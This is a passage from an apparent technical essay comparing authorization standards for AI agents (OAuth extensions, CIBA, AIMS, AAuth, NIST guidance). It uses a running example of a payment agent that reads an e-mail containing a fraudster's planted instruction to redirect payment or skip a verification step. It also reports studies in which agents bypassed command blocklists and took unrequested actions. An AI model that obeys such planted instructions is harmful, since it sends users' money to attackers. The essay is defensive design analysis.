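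Goswami built a prototype with four agents that find and patch vulnerable software packages, and tested it against 12 kinds of threat, first with ordinary tokens and then with the new ones. The 2025 paper reports that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests, but it leaves the full results to a later publication and doesn't state how many attempts were made or how many legitimate requests the system refused. The draft reports that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer than with standard OAuth. The added delay looks small, but there is little evidence yet about the security.

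The main problem is that a hash of a prompt doesn't cover the supplier's e-mail, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do. Goswami acknowledges that ordinary text inserted into a prompt is hard to distinguish from an injection, and that the method for doing so still needs testing in a range of real situations. For each tool, the hash by default covers only the name, description and parameters, so a developer or an attacker could rewrite the payment tool's code without changing the hash. But correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions does change the hash, and the agent then can't get tokens until someone registers it again.

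The hash is still useful for detecting unapproved changes to an agent's configuration. That is a different problem from Alice's.

### The Agent Authorization Profile

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) puts the task in the token. Alice's token could contain the purpose "pay_supplier_bill", permission for the action "execute.payment" with constraints, and a requirement for human approval of that action.

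The payments service must check that each request is consistent with the stated purpose, but it only has to confirm that the task has an identifier and that the purpose isn't empty. Judging whether an action fits the purpose is optional, and Cruz leaves the method to each service. A payment to the fraudster fits "pay_supplier_bill" as well as a payment to the supplier does.

The constraints are more concrete, since the service can enforce them without interpreting anyone's intentions. The standard ones limit request rates, web domains, times, data sizes and the like, but not payees or amounts of money, so a payments service would have to define its own. An agent can also exceed a rate limit by getting new tokens, because the service counts requests separately for each token. Cruz recommends five-minute tokens for high-risk changes. If Alice's firm allowed one payment per hour, an agent that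 got a new token every five minutes could make 12 an hour. If an issuer forgets to include any constraints, the token allows the action without limits.

The approval rule is the most useful part. Because the rule is in the signed token, invoice-agent can't remove it, and the payments service must refuse the payment until a person has approved it. The draft doesn't specify how the person gives approval. Cruz last revised the draft in February 2026, and it expired in August.

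### Purchases that bring new access

An agent can also pay the right party and still get something the user didn't want. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order, price and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with administrator access. A check on the payment can't catch this, because the payment records would be the same for a harmless computer.

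In one design, a broker between the agent and its providers holds back any resource the agent acquires. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, and activates it only if those capabilities are within the limits for the task. The agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, and never sees the underlying credential. Each later use requires a new single-use permit.

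The limits apply to everything the agent has acquired, so it can't get around them by opening four free accounts under different names. A refund doesn't restore the agent's allowance, because a provider may return the money and leave the credential working.

Zhu and Wang proved eight safety properties and tested the rules on 60 prepared sequences of events. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also tested it with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container.

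These results show that the software follows its rules on cases its designers wrote, but not how it would respond to an attacker who looks for cases they missed. The proofs also assume that every acquisition and every protected use passes through the broker, and that the policy is correct. An agent with an ordinary web browser could sign up for a service outside the broker's control. The design also wouldn't have helped Alice, because a transfer to a fraudster gives the agent no new access for the broker to inspect.

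### Approval on a separate device

For a payment, the authorization server can ask Alice about the exact order just before it happens. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify a way to do this without a browser on the device where the request starts. The specification is usually called CIBA. They had in mind cases such as a customer who uses a phone to approve a payment at a shop's terminal, but the shop's terminal could just as well be an agent:

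1. Invoice-agent's program sends a request directly to the authorization server. It identifies itself and Alice, and includes the authorization details for the payment.
2. The server returns a request number at once and contacts Alice's phone.
3. Alice authenticates on her phone, checks the payee and amount, and approves.
4. The program receives an access token for this payment.
5. It sends the order to the payments service with the new token.

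Step 4 can happen in three ways. The program can repeatedly request the token from the server (poll), the server can notify the program when the token is ready (ping), or the server can send the token itself (push). Push is a poor fit for agents with short-lived certificates, because the server should tie the token to the certificate the program used in step 1. If that certificate lasts an hour and Alice answers after two hours, the token may be useless when it arrives. With poll and ping, the program collects the token using its current certificate.

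CIBA lets the client supply a short message for Alice to read on her phone, and ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires this message to state the purpose when a business asks for a customer's details. If an agent's model writes the message, a planted instruction could make the model describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The authorization server should therefore take the payee and amount from the authorization details and display them itself.

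Many agents instead show an "Allow" button in their own window before they use a tool. Clicking it isn't authorization, because the payments service has no evidence of the click. If invoice-agent already has a token that allows any payment, it can pay whether Alice clicks or not. Kasselman and colleagues also distinguish local confirmation from authorization, according to API Evangelist's summary of their proposal, and use CIBA when the authorization server decides that a person must approve. The button is still useful because a program that works properly will stop when she clicks "no".

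Alice cannot tell from either method whether the account belongs to the supplier. Displaying "You have never paid this account before" on her phone would probably protect her better than displaying the account number alone.

### Approval in the middle of a task

An agent may not know that it needs approval until a service refuses its call. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for this, insufficient_authorization_details. When the payments service refuses a call, it can include an object describing the permission the agent needs. Invoice-agent's program can put this object directly into a new authorization request, have Alice approve the request on her phone, and retry the call. Zehavi also defines a way for programs to look up the fields that each type of permission requires, a feature missing from RFC 9396.

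This would save a lot of custom code, but the service builds the object from the agent's own order. If that order contains the fraudster's account, Alice will be prompted on her phone to approve that account. A busy user may assume that the bank has already checked it.

Waiting for Alice's approval causes further problems. She may reply four hours later, so the program has to save its place in the task and keep the unfinished payment from going out by another route. In the meantime, the supplier may have corrected the bill or Alice may have paid it herself. If she refuses, the agent may already have taken steps that depended on the payment, such as cancelling an order with another supplier. These specifications cover permissions, so each developer has to work out how to pause a task, which facts to check again and what to undo.

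The request may also come from an agent that Alice doesn't know. If supplier-check needs approval to buy a credit report, her phone might show only supplier-check's name, but she would also need to see that it is working for invoice-agent on her bill.

Asking the user to approve every action isn't practical either. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one that examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. That paper found that agents routinely had either unrestricted access to files or workflows that kept stopping for approval. A sensible compromise would be to ask Alice to approve only payments that go to new accounts or exceed a certain amount, but somebody has to write that rule and decide where to enforce it.

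### Should the credential carry the user's intent?

One view is that intent should be checked outside the credential standards, either by the application or by a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to each request. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when it is made, instead of relying on broad trust granted beforehand. A policy engine can take into account an e-mail that the agent reads after it gets its token, and it can keep a running total of what the agent has spent across several services. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) is at least compatible with this view, since it covers consent and delegation for agents without defining new token claims.

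Some evidence suggests that such checks work. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. That figure doesn't show how much legitimate work the policy also blocked, and the result holds only if nobody compromises the checking software.

Written rules can also be badly wrong. Another study in Rashidi's review tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. All the enforcement methods in the review assume that the policy's author is honest, and none deals with mistakes in the policy or with agents that do harmless things the user didn't request. In one set of tests, agents did such things in up to 17.1% of cases.

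The opposing view is that credentials must state what the user intended, because another company often runs the service that acts on a request. The payments service can't see the decisions of a policy engine at Alice's firm, and it has no protection if the agent bypasses that engine. Goswami argues that the control belongs at the APIs because agents affect the outside world through them. A signed permission for one payee and one amount lets the payments service refuse a different payment even if the agent's operator is careless or dishonest. The signed permission is also much better evidence in a dispute than a scope, because it records what Alice approved.

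There is a strong case for putting exact values in the credential for payments, because the payments service can easily compare two amounts or two account numbers. But the service has no access to Alice's e-mail, so it can't detect that the account number came from a line a stranger could have written. A gateway at the operator's end can detect this and hold the payment until someone has checked the account. For open-ended tasks, nobody can write down the exact values beforehand, so the policy engine has to do most of the checking.

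The same description of a payment could serve both purposes. Brossard proposes writing authorization details in the format of AuthZEN, an OpenID standard for querying policy engines, with Alice as the subject and the payment as the resource. The engine would still need a rule about unfamiliar account numbers, which someone at Alice's firm would have to think of before the fraudster's e-mail arrived.

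## Combining the standards, and whether new ones are needed

To protect Alice's payment, a developer has to combine standards from several groups, since each group's standards cover only its own part. The most developed plan for doing this is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model proposed by Kasselman and colleagues. The six engineers work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

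In the July 2026 version, the last before the IETF's WIMSE group adopted the draft, AIMS is a conceptual model and defines no new protocol. One product can perform all its functions, or several systems can share them. It has eight layers, and each relies on the ones below it. From the bottom up:

| Layer | What it involves | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one name per agent, which stays the same | spiffe://alicefirm.example/agents/invoice-agent |
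| Credentials | A key tied to that name, with an expiry time | A one-hour certificate |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal, after a check on the agent and its surroundings | A helper process checks the software image |
| Authentication | Proof that the agent holds the key, in the connection or in each request | Mutual TLS and a signed order |
| Authorization | OAuth permission, for a user or for the agent itself | A token for one payment of €480 |
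| Monitoring and remediation | Records of decisions, and a quick response to warnings | A log, and a notice if Alice withdraws her approval |
| Policy | The rules for all the layers below | "Ask Alice before paying a new account" |
| Compliance | A comparison of the records with the policy | An auditor checks that the program asked her |

A mistake in a low layer affects every layer above it. If the helper process gives invoice-agent's certificate to the wrong program, every later signature, token and log entry will wrongly name invoice-agent. Their accuracy therefore depends on the check during provisioning, but the draft doesn't require any particular check, so the evidence can range from a measurement signed by the computer's hardware to the operator's own assurance. Two companies can both follow AIMS even if one checks much more than the other, and the payments service can't tell them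 apart unless the credential describes the check.

AIMS also lets an agent call an older service that doesn't support certificates or JWTs, by exchanging its main credential for one that the service accepts. A company can therefore adopt the model gradually, though the exchanged credential may be much weaker.

### What each log entry must contain

Kasselman and colleagues require at least the following in the audit records.

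| Required information | A possible entry for Alice's payment |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | Invoice-agent's SPIFFE address |
| The user or system it acts for, if any | alice-7291 |
| The resource or tool | The payments service |
| The action requested and the decision | Create payment: allowed |
| The time and a number for matching related records | 10:01:01 UTC, 97c1f0e2 |
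| The agent's condition or risk level, where it influenced the decision | Expected software image, low risk |
| Any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause | None |

This entry would be just as accurate if invoice-agent had paid the fraudster. The minimum doesn't explicitly include the amount, the payee, the text the model read or any evidence that Alice approved the order. A payments company should record the whole order, and the agent's operator should keep at least a hash of the context.

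The records must also be tamper-evident, but the draft doesn't specify how or require an outside party. An operator could probably comply by keeping his own hash chain, even though he could rewrite the whole chain.

### What the draft leaves out

AIMS doesn't cover the format of the policy, the criteria for compliance or how to turn a task into permissions. It also leaves out communication inside and between the tools an agent calls.

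It makes sense to leave policy and compliance to each organisation, because a hospital and a small firm face different laws and risks, and one set of rules would suit neither. The draft still expects policies to be versioned and open to review.

Leaving out the first step is harder to defend, because every later check enforces the permission that step produces. A company can follow AIMS and still let the model translate the task (a "mission" in the draft) into a permission while the fraudster's e-mail is in the model's context.

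### One payment from start to finish

Suppose that Alice's firm and the payments service implement a complete design. It follows AIMS, and adds exact payment details and outside time-stamps. Alice has paid this supplier before, and the payments service has saved the account as "supplier-33". She has already allowed invoice-agent to read her e-mail and her list of payees. The payment then goes like this:

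1. Invoice-agent's program starts and receives its key and certificate.
2. Alice asks it to pay the bill. The program reads the bill and prepares a request for permission to make one payment of €480 to supplier-33.
3. Supplier-check gets its own token, compares the account on the bill with the saved one and reports that they match.
4. Alice's phone shows her the payee and the amount. She approves with a passkey, a private key that replaces her password.
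5. The program signs the order and sends it with a token for this payment.
6. The payments service checks the order and passes it through its internal programs.
7. If Alice changes her mind, the authorization server notifies the payments service.
8. The program writes a record, and an outside authority time-stamps its hash.

| Step | Standard | What it establishes | Whom one must trust | Still unproved |
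|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | SPIFFE or WIMSE certificate | The key belongs to the program registered as invoice-agent | The firm's certificate authority and administrator | Which model and instructions the program uses |
| 2. From task to permission | None | Nothing | The program's developer | That the permission matches what Alice wants |
| 3. Supplier check | OAuth token exchange | Supplier-check may read the payees on Alice's behalf | The authorization server | That its report is correct |
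| 4. Approval | CIBA with authorization details | Someone with Alice's passkey approved this payee and amount | The authorization server and Alice's phone | That Alice read the request and the bill is genuine |
| 5. Order | TLS 1.3, certificate-bound token and HTTP Message Signatures | The order came from the holder of invoice-agent's key, and nobody changed it | Whoever protects the key | Why the program sent it |
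| 6. Processing | Transaction token | The internal programs are handling the same order | The payments service | That the supplier received the money |
| 7. Withdrawal | Short-lived tokens and Shared Signals | The payments service knows that access has ended | The authorization server, and the service that must act on the notice | That the program has stopped |
| 8. Record | Time-stamp token, possibly with a SCITT log | The record hasn't changed since the time-stamp | The time-stamping authority and any log operator | That the record is true and complete |

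Suppose the bill contains the fraudster's account number, and his planted line makes the model skip supplier-check. The money still goes to the supplier, because the order names only supplier-33 and the payments service uses the account saved under that name. But this works only because the developer chose to use saved payees in step 2, the only step without a standard. If the program had copied the account number from the bill, the standards in the other seven steps would have worked just as before, and Alice's phone would have shown her the fraudster's account.

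The design also relies heavily on the authorization server, which issues the tokens in steps 3 to 5 and sends the notice in step 7. An attacker who controlled it could approve payments without Alice.

The two agents and the payments service need at least seven credentials for one bill: a certificate for each agent, and separate tokens for the mailbox, the call to supplier-check, the list of payees, the payment and the service's internal programs. Alice's firm would probably buy the agent and its identity system from one company rather than set this up itself, and it would then have to trust that company too.

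### The case for assembling existing standards

Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Lombardo, who works at AWS and helped write the AIMS draft, accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary programs because they choose their calls as they go, often cross between organisations, and may exist for only a few seconds. But they still need names, keys and permissions, which companies already have tested ways to provide. Kasselman made the same argument at a June meeting, saying "AI is software", according to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

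A good reason to agree is that security protocols take years to mature. Researchers were still finding serious attacks on OAuth about four years after its publication, and JWT libraries still contain mistakes that experts warned about long ago. A new protocol for agents would go through much of the same process while agents are already handling money.

Some companies are also adopting this approach. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads log in to their platforms with an existing workload identity instead of a static API key.

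The €480 payment example mostly supports Lombardo. Six of the eight steps can use finished specifications, but transaction tokens are still a draft and step 2 has no standard. This count assumes the firm and the payments service have already arranged to trust each other and that they use SPIFFE's certificates. The WIMSE group's own credential format still had open issues in July, according to the IETF notes from that month's meeting.

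Lombardo concedes that some pieces are missing. One is mid-task approval, because CIBA requires the agent's program to start the process, but it is often the service that discovers approval is needed. In a new draft called *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, the service issues a signed description of the operation. The agent passes it on to the authorization server, which asks the user and issues a token for that transaction only. The signature prevents a faulty agent from changing €4,800 to €480 in the description that Alice sees.

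Another new draft, WISE, extends shared signals to workloads, so one organisation can tell another that an agent's key has changed or that it no longer trusts the agent. Lombardo treats these drafts as support for his view, since each extends an existing standard in one place. They also show that "assembly" involves a fair amount of new design.

### Where OAuth and agents don't fit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*. The engineers, from China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC, examine eleven uses of agents and find six major gaps in OAuth. They describe a fundamental mismatch, but they want the OAuth group to develop extensions and don't propose a replacement.

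In one example, a user asks an assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, she gets a request for the scopes "parks.book" and "calendar.write". She may not connect the request with the picnic, and it looks much like a phishing attempt. She can accept or refuse, but she can't ask which park the assistant chose or what it costs. If she cancels the picnic, no standard command withdraws all the permissions for that task without affecting the assistant's other work.

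OAuth's existing extensions can handle part of this. Authorization details can show the park and the price once the assistant knows them. An authorization server can also create a separate grant for each task, so that revoking the grant ends that task's access. But the picnic involves a calendar, a map service and a park office, which may each use a different authorization server. The user would then have to revoke several grants or rely on the assistant to do it.

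Shared budgets are harder to enforce. Chen and colleagues describe a traveller who allows 100 units for a trip and uses one agent to book flights and another to book hotels, at companies that don't share an authorization server. If each agent gets permission to spend up to 100, a flight for 70 and a hotel for 60 are both valid, but together they cost 130. Splitting the budget equally would prevent this, but it would also block a flight for 70 and a hotel for 20, which together cost only 90.

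A new token format wouldn't enforce a spending limit shared by two agents, because something has to keep a running total. The simplest solution is to make both agents pay through the same service and have that service keep the total. For other limits, such as the total amount of data that several agents may copy, there may be no single service that all the agents use.

The best argument for a new standard concerns agents that deal with organisations their operators have never dealt with. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might place an order with a new supplier. The supplier needs to know which company runs the agent, whether an employee authorised the order, and whether the company has withdrawn that authority. The existing method for carrying authorisation between organisations requires their authorization servers to exchange keys first. Chen and colleagues also want the supplier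 to be able to decide without contacting the manufacturer's servers, but still learn of a withdrawal within a known time.

Public certificates and metadata can show which Internet domain an agent belongs to, but not whether the company behind the domain pays its bills. Businesses use credit checks and advance payment with unfamiliar customers, and agents will probably need the same safeguards. A better protocol could make an order easier to verify, but the supplier would still need a reason to trust the customer.

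OAuth token exchange defines a standard way to nest act claims for a chain of agents, although Chen and colleagues claim there is none. However, it doesn't give the recipient a way to check each step independently of the authorization server. Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they ask for proof that a person approved the exact details of an action. They point out that an agent can click "Approve" itself, so the approval should happen somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the user's phone.

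### Two proposals called AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, has proposed a separate protocol for agents called AAuth. He published its eleventh revision, *AAuth Protocol* (2026), as an individual Internet-Draft on 25 September. In the March version, *AAuth* (2026), Hardt argues that OAuth solved a specific problem, which was that people gave their passwords to websites that wanted data from other websites. He considers OAuth the right choice for that purpose and intends AAuth to complement it.

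In the March design, the agent signs every request using HTTP Message Signatures, without bearer tokens or shared secrets. Hardt combines the identities of the agent and the user in one process, and lets a service require more proof when more is at stake. A website that only needs to limit abuse can require less proof than a bank. A service can also reply that a request is still pending, and invoice-agent can check again after Alice wakes up.

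AAuth now covers tasks as well. Karl McGuinness, who has worked on several OAuth extensions, had called it a better starting point than OAuth for agents but objected that it had nowhere to keep the authority for a long task. He withdraws that objection in *AAuth now has a mission layer* because an agent can now propose a mission for approval.

AAuth's main security advantage is that it has no weaker mode to fall back on. It requires a signature on every request, so a service can't skip checking signatures and still follow the protocol. In OAuth, a service without DPoP support will usually treat a DPoP token as a bearer token.

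But OAuth can gain many of the same features. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group spent a meeting in September on a proposal to tie tokens to keys with HTTP Message Signatures. AAuth also helps only where services adopt it, and a service that hasn't added DPoP in three years may be slow to add a whole protocol. Operators would have to run both systems for a long time. A mission also doesn't solve the altered-bill problem, since a user can approve a mission that contains the wrong account.

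AAuth makes most sense for new services that expect their clients to be mainly agents. A payments service that already uses OAuth would probably gain more by requiring proof of possession and exact payment details. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reports that AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

The other AAuth extends OAuth 2.1 for people who reach an agent by phone or text message and so can't log in through a browser (Rosenberg and White, 2025, *AAuth*). Their slides, *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, call this the "truck driver problem". Today such an agent may use a service account with access to many customers' data. Under the proposal, the agent collects personal details during the conversation and obtains a token for that customer alone, so a mistake by the model can affect only one customer.

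Personal details are weak proof of identity, because a fraudster who knows Alice's address and date of birth could call and pretend to be her. Call centres often accept the same details from callers today, so a narrow token would still be an improvement, but it shouldn't be enough to authorise a payment to a new account.

Rosenberg and White also wanted long-running agents to choose a scope from a plain-language description and then ask a person to approve it. Their draft expired in April 2026, but the OAuth group is still working on how to approve actions during a task.

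### NIST's position

NIST's position is closer to Lombardo's than to Hardt's. In the August post, Fisher and Galluzzo describe today's identity standards as the foundation for future agent protocols, but say the standards will have to evolve. They say organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for a single service, and blame many current problems on teams that skip this step to get an agent working quickly.

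They are more cautious about consumers. A company can register its own agents, but an online shop has little control over the agents its customers use. If a customer has shared her password with her agent, the shop may not be able to tell them apart. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at credentials for agents that are tied to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. This seems right, and it's a serious problem for any design with seven credentials unless software hides them all from the user.

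In the February concept paper for its project on agent identity, NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information should identify them. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October and moved from common mistakes to design principles. NIST plans to publish further guidance and an online collection of resources. The project is meant to demonstrate how companies can use the standards in practice, so it may provide better evidence about the "assembly gap" than the debate has so far.

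### What the November IETF meeting left open

Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme in the sessions on OAuth, workload identity and auditing at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. She found that much of the discussion concerned old problems that agents make larger and faster-moving.

The auditing session, AUDIT, was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group. Kühlewind (2026) requested such a session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that agents working across many services and organisations make it hard to establish who is accountable. The IETF declined that request in July, according to the document's history, but held a session on the topic in November.

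AUDIT addresses a weakness in the design for Alice's payment. The number 97c1f0e2 identifies the transaction only inside the payments service. Supplier-check and invoice-agent may use other numbers in their logs, and an investigator would then have to match the records by time. Chen and colleagues also note that OAuth tokens have no standard claim for a common audit number. In one possible design, every participant keeps its own records and passes a shared reference with each request, and outside parties can log the records independently.

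The IETF doesn't appear to have announced a working group for this by early December, and it hasn't settled the dispute over new protocols. AIMS has an advantage because the WIMSE working group has adopted it, while Hardt's AAuth remains an individual draft. Anyone can still develop AAuth elsewhere.

### Identifying the agent can identify its user

Flanagan asks why services want to identify agents, and how this affects the people the agents work for. If an agent serves only one person or one small firm, its name effectively identifies the user. For example, the identifier spiffe://alicefirm.example/agents/invoice-agent reveals Alice's firm to every service that sees it, even if her name never appears in a token.

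AIMS makes this harder to avoid because each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same. A payments service, a credit agency and a travel site could compare their logs to see which requests came from the same agent. Kasselman and colleagues want tokens to reveal as little as possible, and forbid exposing the user's identity to unrelated services. But these measures mainly protect the token's contents, and services can still identify the agent by its certificate or signature.

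An opaque identifier protects privacy only a little. Carleton gives each agent on a shared platform an opaque identifier that the platform never assigns to another agent, so a service can't read Alice's name in it but can still recognise her agent whenever it returns.

Using a different identifier for each service would make the requests much harder to link. This conflicts with AIMS's rule, and with the purpose of AUDIT, because an investigator needs to link records that a credit agency must not link. The operator could keep a private list of which identifiers belong together and disclose it only in a dispute, but the investigator would then depend on the operator, who may be under suspicion.

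How much identification is reasonable depends on the request. The payments service already knows Alice, so it learns little more from the agent's name, and it needs the name to block a faulty agent. A website that offers public information usually doesn't need to know whose agent is reading it. It may need to limit the number of requests, but it can do that without a permanent name for every visitor.

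The records can also expose people who never used an agent. Supplier-check may look up the supplier's owner, who has no part in the authorization and may not know about it. Chen and colleagues call such a person a data subject, and want the evidence of authorization to show that the agent accessed a third party's data and who allowed it. This evidence would help the owner challenge the access later, but it would also put more information about the owner in the log.
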